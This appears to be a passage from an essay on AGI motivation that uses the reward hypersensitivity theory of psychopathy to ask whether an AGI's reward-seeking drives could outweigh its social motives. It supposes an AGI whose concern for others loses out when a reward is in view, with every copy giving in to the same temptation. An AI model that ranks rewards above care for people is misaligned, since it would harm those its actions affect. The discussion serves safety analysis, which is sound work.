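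The size of a reward also means something different in an AI than in a person. If programmers double every reward in a system, its best course of action stays the same, just as tripling all the weights in the weighted-choice model changes nothing. Many training methods, such as Yoshida and Man's, cancel most of the difference in scale by adjusting the learning signal to a standard size. An AI's appetitive drive can therefore be excessive only relative to its other motives. In a person, extra dopamine might strengthen the desire for money while leaving sympathy as it was.

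An AGI's other drives could outweigh its social motives without anything like the biology behind the human evidence. An AGI has no autoreceptors, no history of drug use and no background level of dopamine for a cue to rise above, so brain scans of prisoners are not evidence about how its motives will compare. The danger in the capped-aversion example also does not depend on the reward hypersensitivity theory of psychopathy, and would remain even if no psychopathic person's social motives had ever been outweighed.

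Buckholtz suggested that a psychopathic person's concern may lose its influence only while a reward is in view. A brain-like AGI might have the same weakness if its designers copied the way human motives change in strength with the situation. If the weights on its motives stayed fixed, its choices would be easier to predict, but every copy would give in to the same temptation.
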